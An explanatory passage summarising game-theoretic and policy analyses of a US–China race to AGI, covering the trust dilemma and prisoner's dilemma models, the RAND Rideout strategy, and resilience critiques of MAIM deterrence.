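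Katzke and Futerman describe the result as a *trust dilemma*, in which each country prefers restraint as long as the other also holds back. In their example, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each side and a mutual race is worth 1. If only one side races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A country should then hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will do the same. The threshold is this low because racing alone brings only 2. If it brought 9, restraint would make sense only when the chance was better than even. They want mutual inspections, and think a superintelligence project would be conspicuous enough for these to work.

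*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND study by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), models two countries that each choose a normal or an accelerated pace. The first to reach AGI receives A and the other receives a smaller amount, B, but the study does not fix the size of the prize. If either country accelerates, both lose c, which represents the added risk of disaster. When both choose the same pace, each has a 50% chance of being first. When only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x.

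A country that accelerates while its rival holds back raises its chance of winning from 0.5 to 1 − x. It gains by doing so if

(0.5 − x) × (A − B) > c.

Suppose A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.3. Accelerating alone is then worth 0.2 × 80, or 16, before subtracting the cost c. If c is 10, each country does better by accelerating whatever the other does. But when both accelerate, each has the same even chance as before and is 10 worse off, which makes this a *prisoner's dilemma*. If c is 20, neither country gains by breaking a mutual restraint, but a country whose rival is already racing still does better by racing too, because it will suffer the cost in any case.

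In a version with repeated rounds, countries also earn ordinary returns from AI until AGI arrives. With c at 10, the net temptation to accelerate is 6. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in the current round, restraint holds as long as a country earns at least 0.67 more per round by keeping to the normal pace than by accelerating alone. If the chance is 50%, the difference must be at least 6. An agreement that holds while AGI seems distant could therefore collapse as AGI gets closer.

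The model leaves out the possibility that the follower gains by copying the leader cheaply. It also treats the prize and the danger as independent, whereas Katzke and Futerman argue that they grow together. If c were always 30% of the gap between A and B, the gap would cancel out of the condition. With x at 0.3, restraint would then be stable whether the prize was a modest export market or control of the world, because 30% is more than the 20 percentage points that acceleration adds to a country's chance of winning. If c were only 10% of the gap, both countries would race for any prize. The case for restraint therefore depends less on the size of the prize than on whether the danger grows in proportion to it.

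Governments will act on their own estimates of what control of transformative AI would bring, and those estimates could be wrong. Weisiger thinks the first-mover advantage is fairly small, and that AGI will destabilise military relations only if leaders believe exaggerated claims about it. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that in RAND's exercises with policy experts, participants who expected a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response that would bypass the government's normal procedures.

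In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, written for RAND, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose a strategy that doesn't depend on knowing how large an advantage AGI would bring. They consider the expectation of an "overwhelming and enduring" advantage dangerous in itself because it drives an all-out race. Under their strategy, the United States would make its AI industry harder to disrupt and prepare to counter new AI-enabled weapons as rivals developed them. It would not try to win the race or slow AI down.

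MAIM draws on the Cold War, when secure arsenals made a surprise attack pointless. Mazarr argues that it misreads that history, because peace depended on each side's ability to survive an attack, not on a constant threat to launch one. He proposes spreading out and hardening data centres, strengthening infrastructure, and having Washington and Beijing promise not to attack each other's AI programmes. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, adds the economic argument that a country which suffers less from AI accidents and misuse may come out ahead of one with better models.

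Resilience can make a reckless project harder to stop, because a data centre that can survive sabotage is harder for everyone to shut down. Moving backup systems, replacing old software and building defences against unfamiliar weapons could also take years. The Rideout strategy would work well if the leader's advantage grew slowly enough for rivals to adapt. If an intelligence explosion led to a disarming strike within months, rivals would have to rely on the defences they already had.
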